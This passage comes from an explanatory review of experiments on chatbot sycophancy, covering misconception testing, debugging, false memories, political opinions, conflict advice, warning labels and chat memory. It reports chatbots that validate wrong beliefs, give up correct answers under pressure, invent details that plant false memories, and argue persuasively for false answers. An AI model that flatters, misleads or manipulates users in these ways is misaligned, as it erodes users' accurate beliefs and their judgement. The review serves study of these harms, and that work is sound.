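The flattering chatbot seems to have done less damage than the confirming one or the default assistant. But with about 100 people in each group, roughly 12, 8 and 6 people found the rule. Those differences are too small to show that flattery is harmless or helpful, though they give no reason to think it made things worse.

That would make sense, because a compliment contains no information about the numbers and people can ignore it, while the set 8-10-12 is real evidence and doesn't look suspicious. But the flattering version also chose its own sets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the examples. Researchers could separate them by showing all participants the same sets and adding praise for only half of the participants.

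There is some evidence that tone matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, whether true or false. When the chatbot disagreed with someone, the odds that it would win them over were about 1.8 times as high in conversations where it flattered them, after allowing for the other tactics it used. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the difference. But flattery could plausibly make people more receptive to an argument. If so, a less flattering chatbot would persuade people a little less, but it could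 still mislead them with its choice of examples.

### When the chatbot takes the participant's side

In the first four of the five conversations, the chatbot argued twice for the answer the participant had already given. About 200 students had such conversations in the third of the four experiments. Their confidence in the answer they shared with the chatbot fell by an average of 8 points on a scale from 0 (certain of the other answer) to 100 (certain of this one), so agreement does not always make people more confident.

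This doesn't mean that agreement causes doubt. Jones and colleagues picked questions on which each student was especially confident, so confidence had little room to rise, and people tend to give more moderate ratings when they rate their most extreme answers again. The average also combines right answers with wrong ones. About half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, so some of them knew that the chatbot had been wrong every time and could take its agreement as a sign that their own answer was wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's agreement will make an already confident person surer.

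Disagreement had a much larger effect. When the chatbot argued against the students' answers, their confidence moved 53 points towards its side. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot arguing for the truth would persuade about 77% of people who were 90% confident in a wrong answer. For someone with a firm misconception, then, an agreeable reply may do harm mainly by taking the place of a correction.

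The same persuasiveness is dangerous when the chatbot is wrong. In the last conversation of the third experiment, it always argued against an answer the student had got right, usually with near-certainty. Among students who had received no feedback, the chatbot changed 48% of answers if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and 38% if it had been right in all four, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who had learned the correct answers as they went along, it changed 21% if it had been wrong in all four and 67% if it had been right. Students needed an outside source to learn which chatbot to trust. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would achieve, because the researchers had told the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up.

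### Debugging with an agreeable assistant

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied debugging, a more realistic task in which beginners often have wrong ideas of their own. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's income and the other predicted wine quality. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order, with 10 to 15 minutes per program.

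Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read the student's messages and passed a list of the student's misconceptions to the chatbot the student was using. Bo and colleagues instructed one chatbot to validate the student's beliefs anyway. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions. For example, if a student wrongly blamed one kind of error, the first chatbot would help fix a problem that didn't exist, while the second would point out the mistake.

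The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's selections that are correct with the share of all correct cases that it finds. They set the faulty program's score at 0% and the fully repaired program's at 100%. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one. The 5% average is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and results varied so much that some students must have made their program worse.

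The students asked misconceived questions at similar rates with both chatbots, and relied on the advice at similar rates too. But they spent significantly more time acting on bad advice with the highly sycophantic chatbot. One student asked a question based on a misconception, got a supportive reply with irrelevant code, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

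Bo and colleagues had students rate 12 statements about the program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot significantly reduced students' confidence in their wrong beliefs, while the highly sycophantic one didn't significantly change it. The second result is closer to a failure to remove misconceptions, though Bo and colleagues describe it as sycophancy reinforcing them. Neither chatbot significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already correct, and the number of correct beliefs at the end didn't differ significantly between the two.

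Correcting students didn't always work, either. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the income program couldn't be overfitting, which means matching its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

A sample of 24 is enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely. The test Bo and colleagues report implies that the true gap in repair scores could be anywhere from about 17 to 72 percentage points. They also found that sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but 15 of the 24 used them daily, so that comparison depends on very few people. All 24 were students at one university, working on one kind of problem.

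The design probably also exaggerates the effect, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. The correcting chatbot worked from a list of the student's mistakes, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have, so the study compares an agreeable chatbot with an unusually well-informed one. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories. In pilot sessions, people who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar replies from both chatbots, because they hadn't stated a belief for either one to agree with.

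### Does the error last?

None of these experiments checked participants' beliefs later, but an experiment on memory did. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. If someone said yes, a chatbot running on GPT-4 told them they were correct and added invented details about what the camera might have recorded.

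People who talked to this chatbot falsely remembered 36% of the planted details, compared with 27% for people who talked to a scripted chatbot that asked the same questions but gave no feedback. The feedback therefore added about 10 percentage points. A week later, the figures were 37% and 28%. People who got no misleading questions falsely remembered 11%, but using them as the comparison would overstate the effect of agreement, because the questions themselves planted errors.

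After a week, the participants who had received feedback were also more confident in their false memories, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 3. But any false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.79 average must include people who had none and were scored as 0. Some of the difference therefore reflects how many people had false memories rather than how strongly they held them.

The chatbot also defended the false details whether or not participants believed them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. So the experiment shows that people can retain an error for a week after a chatbot confirms it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

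### Misconceptions that people already hold

The most direct test would be to find people who hold a misconception about health, science or the news, have a chatbot affirm it for some and correct it for others, and then measure everyone's confidence again. Few researchers seem to have tried anything like this. *Pushback in a Haystack* compared the two kinds of reply, but with exam statements instead of beliefs people already held.

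Other studies cover only part of this question. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot told people a common health myth, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a web page then corrected it. This can show which correction people accept, but the chatbot introduced the myth whether or not they already believed it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot that corrected false claims lowered people's belief in them, but didn't give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods themselves.

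Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, came closer, because their 375 participants already held the misconceptions. Each participant rated 16 statements about psychology, such as "We only use 10% of our brain's full potential", and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. They then had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about that belief, read a textbook-style passage that refuted it, or chatted with the same model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. These are the average belief ratings, from 0 to 100, of the people who completed every stage:

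| Group | Before | Immediately after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting chatbot | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The chatbot's advantage over the textbook was no longer statistically significant after two months, but people corrected by either one still believed the myths less than people who had chatted about something else. Those people's belief fell by 14 points without any correction.

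A fourth group, whose chatbot agreed that we use only 10% of our brains, would have come close to the missing experiment. The group's average rating could not have risen much above 91, so a single rating after the conversation might have shown no effect. A more informative test would be to correct that group afterwards and see whether its belief fell as far as everyone else's.

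## Does agreement harden opinions and change decisions?

Researchers have run larger experiments on questions with no single checkable answer, such as whether the government should restrict guns or who was to blame for a quarrel. These experiments can show whether agreement makes people surer of what they already think, but not directly whether it makes them more mistaken. Some also compare an ordinary chatbot with no discussion of the subject, a comparison the experiments on wrong ideas did not include.

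### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four kinds of chat. One group discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had no extra instructions. The researchers told a second group's chatbot to validate the participants' views, and a third group's to question those views and open people up to other perspectives. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, using a newer model, GPT-5, to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

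According to Iyer, the sycophantic chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The increase in extremity is like moving from 80 to about 83 on a 100-point scale of support for gun control. The default assistant didn't significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Opinions therefore hardened when the chatbot was instructed to agree, and few people give their chatbot such instructions.

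*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an objective chatbot, a default one as the baseline, and two that are sycophantic to different degrees. People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly among the four. Talking the matter over seems to have made most people a little surer, whichever chatbot they used. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and in only 3.6% of those with the default one.

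Sources disagree about whether Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot made users' attitudes less extreme and less certain than the control did. In the abstract of their preprint's first version, Rathje and colleagues write that disagreeable chatbots "decreased attitude extremity and certainty", but don't say what they are comparing against. They could mean lower than before the chat, than in the pet group (the control) or than in the sycophantic group. According to some press reports, the disagreeable chatbot did no better than the control. But Iyer, writing in October 2025, quotes the preprint as giving a 2.28-point fall in extremity "compared to the control condition", so at least one comparison with the pet group showed a reduction. The reports of no difference may concern another experiment, or certainty, for which Iyer gives no such figure. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same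 research as finding that chatbots told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes, which suggests that the results varied.

If both of Iyer's figures are relative to the pet chat, people who used the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots ended up about 5 points apart, and nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeable chatbot softening opinions. A study that compared only those two chatbots would therefore have made the effect of agreement look almost twice as large as it was.

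The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This outcome is the closest to a false belief, because a short chat about immigration doesn't make people more intelligent. But we can't say who overrated their intelligence without testing each person.

### Facts or validation?

A sycophantic chatbot can tell a supporter of gun control that her concern makes sense, or it can give her facts in favour of gun control. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the two. Participants talked to either a sycophantic or a disagreeable chatbot, and each kind had one version that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. The chatbots ran on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

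Rathje and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The researchers conclude that chatbots harden opinions mostly by presenting facts from one side.

That fits the number puzzle and the simulations with selective true evidence. But the experiment again compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeing ones, so some of the effect of facts may have come from the disagreeing chatbot's facts moderating people's views. The experiment found a difference with facts and none without them, but that doesn't prove the two results differ from each other, because validation could have an effect too small for this experiment to detect. The experiment is good evidence that one-sided facts move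 opinions, but weaker evidence that validation doesn't.

The mechanism may work less well for some misconceptions. Gun control has many true facts on each side, so a chatbot can fill a long conversation with either set. Far fewer true facts suggest that coffee stunts growth, so a chatbot supporting the father's belief at the same length would soon have to invent evidence or rely on an isolated study. A misconception with some real evidence behind it, such as one about a drug with a rare side effect, would be easier to support.

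### Who was in the right?

Cheng and colleagues studied people's judgements of their own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. One Reddit poster had left trash in a park that had no trash cans, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

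Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That figure appears to be the average of three results, and therefore to be in percentage points. Models endorsed the advice seekers' actions 48% more than people did, and they endorsed 51% of the condemned Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful acts. If the 48% is also in percentage points, models endorsed about 87% of the advice seekers' actions, compared with 39% for people. The human rate for the Reddit posters is 0% by design, because the researchers selected posters whom readers had condemned. The 47% for harmful acts is the models' own rate, not a comparison with people.

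The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side, which left only 885 of the advice requests for the median model. They therefore estimate how often a model sides with the user when it takes a side, but a user who asks for advice will often get a reply that takes no side.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effect of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally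 acceptable" or as the opposite.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing something about themselves. These are the differences between people who got an endorsing reply and people who got a condemning one:

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
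|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed either rating. Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants who had received a condemning reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

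We can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference came from endorsement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. If condemnation softened people's conviction, as Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot softened opinions, then endorsement alone had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

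In the live chats, it isn't clear which group ended up with the better judgement, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and no one had established that the participants were in the wrong. A chatbot instructed to call every action unjustified will sometimes say this to people who behaved well. Some of the 1.04 points may come from people who did nothing wrong but were persuaded to blame themselves. In the imagined disputes, Reddit's readers had agreed on a verdict, but participants had only just read the story, so they had no existing opinion to harden.

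A quarrel also involves facts, such as what the other person knew or meant. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If a woman's sister missed her birthday because the invitation got lost, and the chatbot never raises that possibility, she could leave the chat surer of a false explanation. But the experiments measured blame and intentions, not beliefs about what had happened.

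### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made without a chatbot to decisions made after chats with ordinary or exaggerated levels of sycophancy. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating someone's tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants read each task, said which way they were leaning, and then made their final decision, either straight away or after a chat of two and a half to four minutes. Every participant did three or four tasks without a chatbot, three or four with a baseline chatbot, and three or four with a more sycophantic one.

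The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline version had instructions to be friendly and brief but none about whether to agree, so it was close to a default assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann made the other version more sycophantic by adding an instruction to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". The suggested opening message to the chatbot included which way the participant leaned. In the average conversation, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

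The main measure was the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned towards a high number and people who had leaned towards a low one. This gap would show a change like Dana and Omar's, who moved apart while their average belief stayed the same. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot narrowed it by 0.216, or about a fifth, with both groups moving somewhat towards each other.

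With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by 0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, so this chatbot could have driven people apart only slightly on average.

Sycophancy still mattered, because the two chatbots had clearly different effects. Talking with the baseline chatbot moderated people's choices, and instructing the chatbot to build confidence removed most of that moderation.

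Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. In the estimate that best matches the question put to the experts, the gap narrowed by 0.134 standard deviations, less than in the main estimate. For the three tasks that offered only two options, this smaller estimate uses people's certainty instead of their choices, because when almost everyone who leans towards an option goes on to choose it, any wavering will narrow the gap.

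The baseline chatbot was estimated to narrow the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap widened with marginal significance in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance could easily produce one such result in 30 tasks.

People also became more confident that they had made the best decision after talking to the baseline chatbot. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people became both more extreme and more certain, but here they became more certain while their choices became more moderate. Some of the extra confidence was probably deserved, because the baseline chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how certain people were that the right choice lay on the side they had first leaned towards, and found no evidence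 that the chatbot had pushed people with opposite leanings apart.

Their transcripts suggest that the content of a reply matters more than its tone. The share of considerations that favoured the user was a stronger predictor of how much choices converged than agreement was, and flattery was the weakest. These are correlations, since participants partly steered their own conversations, but they are consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

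The baseline chatbot doesn't seem to have been unusually restrained. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, about three-quarters supported the user less one-sidedly than the baseline did. All of them were sycophantic to some degree.

Seven of the 30 tasks had an objectively correct answer, and they bear most directly on false beliefs. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in these as in the others. But someone who overestimates a tax bill has only just made the error, has no attachment to it and is talking to a chatbot that can calculate the answer. A person who has believed for years that a vaccine is dangerous may have reasons ready and may not want to give the belief up. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that agreement could have stronger effects on topics tied to people's identities. The more sycophantic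 chatbot also gave the correct answer less often than the baseline chatbot, which matters most for users who start with a false belief.

### Comparing the sizes of effect

The effect in Cheng and colleagues' live chats is by far the largest of the three. Their confidence interval implies that ratings of being in the right had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the 1.04-point difference is roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about a quarter of a standard deviation for willingness to repair.

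The 2.68-point increase in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found is probably much smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations if extremity scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot moved people on each side by about 0.1 standard deviations in the opposite direction. They also mention an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which chats about self-driving cars left people's attitudes largely unchanged.

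Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with condemnation, while the other two teams used comparison groups that didn't discuss the question. If about half of the 0.6 came from condemnation, as with the political opinions, endorsement would account for about 0.3, which is still larger than the effect on political attitudes. People have usually heard the arguments about gun control many times but may never have discussed a particular quarrel with anyone, so one reply can more easily change their minds about the quarrel.

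How easily a chatbot sways someone with a misconception may depend on how long they have held it. Someone who read yesterday that a new vaccine is dangerous may be as easy to sway as someone describing a quarrel, while a person who has heard since childhood that coffee stunts growth may be harder to sway, like a voter with a settled view.

### Is a more extreme opinion a less accurate one?

The middle of an opinion scale isn't necessarily the correct position. Someone could come to support gun control more strongly because she learned something true. If the question is purely about values, there may be no correct position.

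Many political opinions rest partly on factual beliefs, though, and for those we can work out what hardening does. Suppose that a question has a correct answer *T* on a scale whose midpoint is *m*. Two people start at the same distance *d* on either side of the midpoint, and an agreeable chatbot moves each of them outwards by *δ*. Their average squared error changes from

(*T* − *m*)² + *d*² to (*T* − *m*)² + (*d* + *δ*)²

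The second expression is always larger, whatever the correct answer is. For example, suppose the correct answer is 80 and the two people move from 70 and 30 to 73 and 27. The first person's error falls from 10 to 7, and the second person's rises from 50 to 53. Their average error is still 30, but their average squared error rises from 1,300 to 1,429, because squaring gives more weight to large errors. If a chatbot instead moves both people the same distance towards the midpoint between them, and neither crosses it, their average squared error falls.

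This is a reason to worry about a chatbot that hardens everyone's opinion, even when we don't know who is right. But it holds only if the two sides are equal in number and move by equal amounts. If nine people in ten already have the right answer, a chatbot that makes everyone surer will move nine closer to the truth and one further away. People who share a misconception are all wrong, so any increase in their confidence adds to their error.

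None of the political experiments shows that people became more mistaken in this way, because a rating of support for gun control reflects both values and factual beliefs. Researchers could separate the two by also asking factual questions before and after the chat, such as what share of American gun deaths are suicides. They could then check whether people whose opinions hardened had moved towards or away from the official figures.

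## Do people notice the agreement, and what happens with repeated use?

In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*), the validating and challenging chatbots were both designed to be one-sided, but participants saw the validating one as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. They also preferred the validating one when they could choose. A supporter of gun control who hears five arguments for it already thinks all five are true, so the conversation doesn't seem slanted to her.

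Some of this preference could just be a dislike of being challenged, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also tested a neutral chatbot. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

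Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an endorsing chatbot more than a condemning one and were more willing to use it again. UNU reports that participants also rated the two equally objective, and concludes that they couldn't tell which kind they had talked to. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that a chatbot agrees with them and assume it does so because they are right.

People easily detect agreement when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's sycophancy ratings were 2.32 standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for the highly sycophantic chatbots was higher than about 99% of the ratings for the less sycophantic ones.

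Without such a question, people can miss a difference between chatbots even when it greatly affects their work. Most of the 24 students who debugged programs in a study by Bo and colleagues couldn't tell the sycophantic chatbot from the other one. They rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability, although their repairs had been far worse with the sycophantic one. When the interviewers raised the subject, though, half of the students described chatbots they had used elsewhere that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them.

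### Ratings of accurate and agreeable chatbots

Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University compared accuracy with approval in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four chatbots from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and another, the objective version, had instructions to put accuracy above agreement. The other two were sycophantic. The milder one could still gently raise concerns, while the stronger one had instructions to agree even if that meant being inaccurate.

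Naveed and Fain first asked each chatbot factual questions and then repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four. These people rated their chatbot on five-point scales:

| Chatbot | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
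|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective chatbot less than the default one, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. A company that made its chatbot even more agreeable might therefore lose a lot of accuracy without gaining any approval.

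The people who gave these ratings discussed policies with the chatbots. The factual questions were in a separate test, so these people never saw the strongly sycophantic chatbot abandon a correct answer, and we can't tell from their ratings whether people would accept errors they could see. Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the chatbot's manner. The objective chatbot had instructions to stay respectful, but people may still have found it blunt.

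In their other experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one of them a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four chatbots. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between chatbots. People who used the objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra work had no measurable benefit, at least on a task this easy.

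### When agreement costs a chatbot its users' trust

A 2024 experiment seems to contradict all this. In it, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version customised to agree with them. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version.

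Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question, but this doesn't explain the distrust. Sixteen of the 29 loyal users never learned the answers, and 15 of those 16 still said afterwards that the chatbot was unreliable. Most of them blamed its tendency to agree. Their continued use is easier to understand given that following a chatbot that repeats your guess means keeping your guess.

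These people probably saw through the chatbot because they knew they were guessing. Someone who picks August at random and then hears that August is right has reason to be suspicious. The agreement was also heavily exaggerated, and some participants attributed it to the instructions they had typed in for the experiment. But the father who thinks coffee stunts growth doesn't think he is guessing, so he would expect a well-informed chatbot to agree with him.

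The two sets of results are compatible if trust depends on whether users can tell that the answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since a chatbot's earlier errors reduced its influence only on students who had learned the correct answers from another source. If it is right, approval ratings will be least informative about misconceptions, because users are sure of them and have no reason to check.

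Users who notice the agreement don't necessarily mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concerns, 10% were positive, and only 1.3% reported a loss of trust. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants described chatbots as "too pro-me" or as a "yes man", while others valued the validation, often because they had nobody comparable to talk to. Comfort may be a good reason to want an agreeable chatbot, but it doesn't help users check facts.

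### Telling people in advance

A warning might help people who don't recognise sycophancy on their own. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real conflict with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Two stronger banners warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

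The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less willing to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Neither banner made people significantly more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence.

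The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title suggests. People's sense of being right dropped nearly as much as perceived objectivity, which dropped by 0.11, although only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their confidence intervals for the sense of being right extend to 0.19 and 0.20. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but not a large one compared with the gap of about 0.6 that endorsement and condemnation produced in Cheng and colleagues' similar live chats.

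The warned user in the simulations also knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and a warning banner tells people much less than that. Someone who reads that a chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong still has to work out whether she is wrong this time.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most experiments on sycophancy measure beliefs within minutes of a single conversation. Researchers have followed people for two months after a chatbot tried to debunk one of their beliefs, but apparently not after a chatbot affirmed a misconception.

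The longest experiment on repeated agreement is probably the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It measured relationships, not factual beliefs. Its 1,364 participants were representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. One group used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. They chose from 16 personal topics, each about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

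People with the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference for friends and family over the chatbot when they wanted advice than people in the neutral group did. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people.

After each session, participants also rated how certain they felt about their own perspective. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenging group but not significantly more certain than the neutral group, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic group also didn't rate themselves significantly further above the average person than the neutral group did, although Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings after one short chat. In a separate experiment with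 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one conversation with the neutral chatbot did.

These results are evidence against the idea that every agreeable conversation makes users a little more certain. But the study didn't test a chatbot that repeatedly affirmed the same belief. The researchers also reset the chat history each time, whereas many real assistants retain information from earlier conversations.

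### Chatbots that remember their users

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how such memories affect a chatbot's replies. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a short memory profile based on it, and asked them for advice on ten conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

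| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with whole conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* attributes the increase in agreement to long conversations and warns of less accurate answers, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from, so length can't be the main cause. Jain and colleagues gave the models the profile along with a prompt about personalising the reply, and that prompt may also have encouraged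 agreement. Length could still matter for some models, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic even when the researchers filled its context with unrelated conversations.

The tests covered personal advice and political explanations rather than factual claims, and they measured changes in the models' replies but not in the students' beliefs. We therefore don't know whether a chatbot that has stored "worries about his daughter's health" is less likely to correct the father about coffee. The political test gives some reason for concern. When a model could work out a student's politics from the conversation, the student rated its explanations of policy as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. All five models are now more than a year old. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that memory doesn't have to make a chatbot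 more agreeable.

### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

The 19 people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues modelled had far more exposure to chatbots than participants in any experiment. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes where the logs came from and what the chatbots did.

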